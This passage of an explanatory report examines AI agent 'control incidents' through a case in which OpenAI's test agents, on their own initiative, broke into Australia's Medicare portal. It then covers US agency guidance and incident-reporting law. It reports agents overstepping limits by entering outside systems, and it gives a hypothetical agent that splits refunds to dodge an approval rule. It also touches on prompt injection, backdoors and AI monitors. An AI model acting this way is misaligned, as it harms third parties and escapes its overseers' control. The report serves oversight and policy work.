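The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to identify the breach and at least another 29 to send the email. The government had the email for the last nine days before the office learned of the breach. OpenAI may have spent some of the 29 days checking its findings, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

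Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government has since created a taskforce and had its agencies carry out a rapid review. It plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Control incidents and near-misses

The Medicare breach fits the definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. Nobody had directed the agent to break in, and doing so was far outside its research task. The definition covers implicit limits, so the breach would still qualify even if OpenAI's staff had never told the agent not to hack government websites.

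A *near-miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare was arguably at least a near-miss. If OpenAI's software had automatically stopped the agent at that point, the agent would not have reached the Medicare portal.

The agencies distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The Medicare breach was both, but an agent that makes unauthorised payments through an account it is allowed to use might cause only a control incident.

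Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so they aren't the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model that someone has deliberately given a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal triggers. For the online shop's refund agent, the definitions give results like these:

| What the agent does | Classification | What the shop should do first |
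|---|---|---|
| Follows a planted instruction to refund €500 to a stranger | Cybersecurity incident, not primarily a control incident | Stop the payment and block the sender |
| Splits a €900 refund into five of €180, uninstructed, to avoid the approval rule for refunds above €200 | Control incident | Suspend the agent and check its other refunds |
| Tries to split the refund, but the payment software stops it | Near-miss | Find out why it tried, and test the limit again |
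| Refunds the wrong order by mistake, within its limits | Ordinary error | Correct the refund |
| Emails a customer list to a stranger for an unknown reason | Not yet clear, but a personal data breach in any case | Contain the leak and start the legal reporting process |

The last case matters most for reporting because the shop might need weeks to establish whether someone had hijacked the agent, while data protection law may give it only 72 hours to notify the authority. It should therefore decide whom to notify based on the harm and classify the cause later.

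Some incidents have two causes. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to send a file, and the agent breaks into a colleague's account on its own initiative to find it. The instruction arguably didn't cover the break-in. The shop should record both causes, since filtering emails might block the planted instruction but wouldn't address the agent's tendency to break into accounts.

The distinction also affects statistics, because a company could truthfully report no control incidents in a year when attackers had hijacked its agents 50 times. Regulators that want to know how much harm agents cause would need both figures.

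In its press release on the practices, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts that are "outside of the user's intent". That would include a hijacked refund agent. The definition in the practices is more precise and a better basis for a company's records.

### The ten practices

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They may also apply to deployers, and the NSA encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

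The *prepare* stage has two practices. The first is to design and implement technical controls:

- Give the agent only the access it needs, and tell it clearly what its task includes and excludes.
- Use a fresh computing environment for each task where possible, and restrict communication between agents.
- Find and restrict places where an agent could leave something behind, copy a model or run one unmonitored.
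- Limit network access to an approved list where possible, and send all traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Write a policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, and have software enforce it.
- Build a way to stop the agent quickly.
- Assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and test the controls before relying on them.

A list of approved sites might not have protected the Medicare portal, because a site that publishes health statistics is an obvious source for research on medical spending. OpenAI could have reduced the risk further by giving the agent downloaded copies of the public data.

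The second practice is to prepare the organisation and its staff. A company should define what counts as an incident, score severity, run drills, create a channel for outsiders to report problems, and work with independent auditors. Johnson (2026) explains in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that company leaders should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, but only after learning of the risks.

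A simple severity scale, invented here, could have four levels:

1. A control blocks the agent's attempt.
2. The agent breaches a limit but affects only the company's own systems.
3. The agent enters someone else's system.
4. The agent takes personal data or disrupts a service.

The company could decide in advance that level 3 requires a same-day phone call to the system's owner. Staff who discovered something like the Medicare breach would then not have to debate whether it was serious enough to mention.

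At the *detect* stage, the third practice is to monitor for unexpected activity, and the fourth is to test and secure the monitors. The agencies warn against relying only on AI to supervise AI. Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this because their agents produce too much data for people to read. People could still review the monitor's alerts. Suppose, as an illustration, that ten of a billion runs include a break-in. A monitor that catches 90% of break-ins and wrongly flags one harmless run in a million would produce about 1,009 alerts, nine of them real. A small team could read them all. To check the 90% figure, the company could regularly insert simulated break-ins and count how many the monitor flags.

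The *respond* stage is to collect, keep and analyse evidence (practice 5), then mitigate and shut down the undesired activity (practice 6). Keeping evidence can conflict with the advice to use a fresh environment for each task, since deleting the environment may also delete the record. The company should therefore copy logs to separate storage while the agent runs. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach weeks later only because it still had records of the run. When shutting down the activity, the company should also stop any sub-agents and cancel the credentials the agent used or found.

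At the *recover* stage, practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. For example, the company could recreate the conditions of the incident in isolation and confirm that the new control stops the same action. It isn't enough that the agent seems quiet before the restart. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face soon after OpenAI resumed its tests in July.

The *report* stage consists of coordinating with affected parties (practice 8), notifying the government (practice 9) and sharing information publicly (practice 10).

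### The reporting practices applied to Medicare

The practices were published after the Medicare breach, so OpenAI can't have ignored them, but the case shows what following them could change. OpenAI could have telephoned Services Australia by 12 August to coordinate, giving the portal's name, the time of the breach and a first account of what the agent had reached. It could have asked for confirmation that the security team had the message and tried another contact if none came within a day. An email to a public inbox at 2:42 am was a poor substitute, although Services Australia shares some blame for leaving it unread for almost 36 hours.

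Practice 9 would have helped even though the victim was part of a government. Australia's National Office of Cyber Security and AI Safety Institute heard of the breach about nine days after OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had written to both bodies at the same time, they could have alerted Services Australia's senior staff and checked other departments sooner.

Public disclosure requires more care, because announcing a weakness before the victim has fixed it could attract attackers. In the released messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The company and the victim should agree on a date for the announcement, but the victim shouldn't be able to postpone it indefinitely, since the public and other organisations have an interest in knowing what happened.

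### The binding duties

Unlike the voluntary practices, the main binding duties apply only to narrower kinds of incident:

| Law | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Model provider to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
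| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | System provider to the authority of the member state where it occurred | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In effect from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
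| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | Frontier developer to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Due to start in January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability in a product, or severe incident affecting its security | Manufacturer to a national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report | Since 11 September 2026 |
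| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation that decides how and why to use the data, to the data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible; the people affected without undue delay if the risk is high | Since 2018 |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Personal data breach likely to cause serious harm | The organisation that holds the data, to the privacy regulator and the people affected | As soon as practicable; up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | Since 2018 |

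The deadlines generally run from when the organisation learns of the incident, not from when it happens.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines to that vague standard. Signatories must make a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

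SB 53 covers catastrophic harm. It also covers deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The US also has a federal reporting law for critical infrastructure, but its rules are late. Under the planned rules, companies would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The final rule was expected in September (SC Media (2026), *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*), but in November it was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino (2026), *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate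 Waits*). The rule would place the duty on the infrastructure company, which might not know that an AI developer's agent had been inside its systems.

### Whether OpenAI had to tell Australia

None of these laws seems to have required OpenAI to notify Australia promptly. The AI Act comes closest, because Article 55 was already in force, but reading settings and creating a test file would probably not count as a serious incident unless they led to something worse. If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, OpenAI would have had to send a first report to the AI Office in Brussels by 17 August at the latest. It would not have had to send Australia a copy. Lawyers also disagree about how far the Act covers models in testing.

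Article 73 of the EU AI Act didn't yet apply in practice, and the breach involved neither a high-risk system nor an EU country. SB 53 was in force, but there is no evidence of injury, catastrophic harm or the kind of deception it covers, and it requires a report only to California's authorities. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began one day after OpenAI sent its email. It also concerns weaknesses in a manufacturer's own product, and the weakness here was in the Medicare portal.

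Data-breach law wouldn't have helped either. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. Even if the agent had taken patient records, Australian law would have put the duty to report on Services Australia, which held them, and Services Australia didn't know about the breach.

The gap is therefore in who must report and to whom. Breach laws place duties on the victim, which may not know about the breach, while AI laws require the developer to inform its own regulators about a few severe kinds of harm. A better rule would require any operator that learns its agent has entered someone else's system without permission to tell the owner within, say, 72 hours. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to contact Services Australia by 15 August, at least 26 days before it did.

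Such a rule would not have helped during the first 54 days, because it would apply only once the operator knew. It could even give operators a reason not to look. Australia's planned legislation would need to combine the rule with a duty to monitor agents with internet access. The legislation would also need a threshold, so that an agent that opens a wrongly shared document doesn't trigger the same process as one that breaks into a server.

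### Whether the guidance neglects victims

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, Parnes (2026) argues that the US guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. As a co-founder of Mitiga, which helps organisations investigate breaches, Parnes has experience of the victim's side and a commercial interest in it getting more attention.

The criticism is partly fair. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and a developer can decline to follow any of them. A victim can't use practice 8 to demand logs, compensation or prompt notification. Services Australia would have benefited more from advice on how to recognise an agent's activity in the agency's records, preserve evidence and decide which developers to contact.

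But practice 8 of the guidance directly concerns victims, and practice 2 includes a channel for receiving reports and information from affected third parties. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July if it had known which company to contact. Controls on the developer's side also protect people who have never heard of the developer. Preventing the Medicare break-in would have helped Services Australia more than any advice on responding to it.

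Victims need separate guidance and, more importantly, a right to be notified. Hugging Face detected its intruders through its own monitoring, which suggests advice on detection would be worthwhile. But a small organisation with an old website can't be expected to match the abilities of an AI developer's agents, so it has to rely mostly on the developer for protection.

### Unclear responsibilities

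NIST has acknowledged that organisations don't know who should do what after an incident. On 2 November 2026 it published IR 8621, a report on a workshop that drew more than 400 participants that May. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so it includes the hijackings that the October definition mostly leaves out. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work, including clarifying how model developers, deployers and users should coordinate and what each is responsible for. NIST also plans to work on monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing, and to update its general incident response guidelines, last revised in 2025.

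Part of the confusion is that "reporting" can mean different things. Slides from the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was a third kind of reporting, a warning to the victim. A company could do the first two well without telling the victim.

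Suppose the shop's refund agent, without instruction, starts sending customers' addresses to an outside courier service. The model developer may have a record of the text but not know that the shop never approved the courier. The software firm can see that the agent used an unusual tool, but only the shop knows which customers to contact. Each company might reasonably assume that another is dealing with the problem, so none may act.

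Data protection law settles part of the duty to report. The shop decides how and why to use its customers' data, so it must notify the authority of a breach. If the software firm handles the data on the shop's behalf, it must tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. These duties wouldn't apply if the agent had instead broken into the courier's server and taken no personal data.

The shop can fill much of the gap by contract. It could require the software firm to report any control incident, near-miss or suspected hijacking within 24 hours, keep the relevant logs, and obtain the same commitment from the model developer. The contract should also name the company that will call an outside victim, because otherwise the courier may wait as long as Services Australia did.
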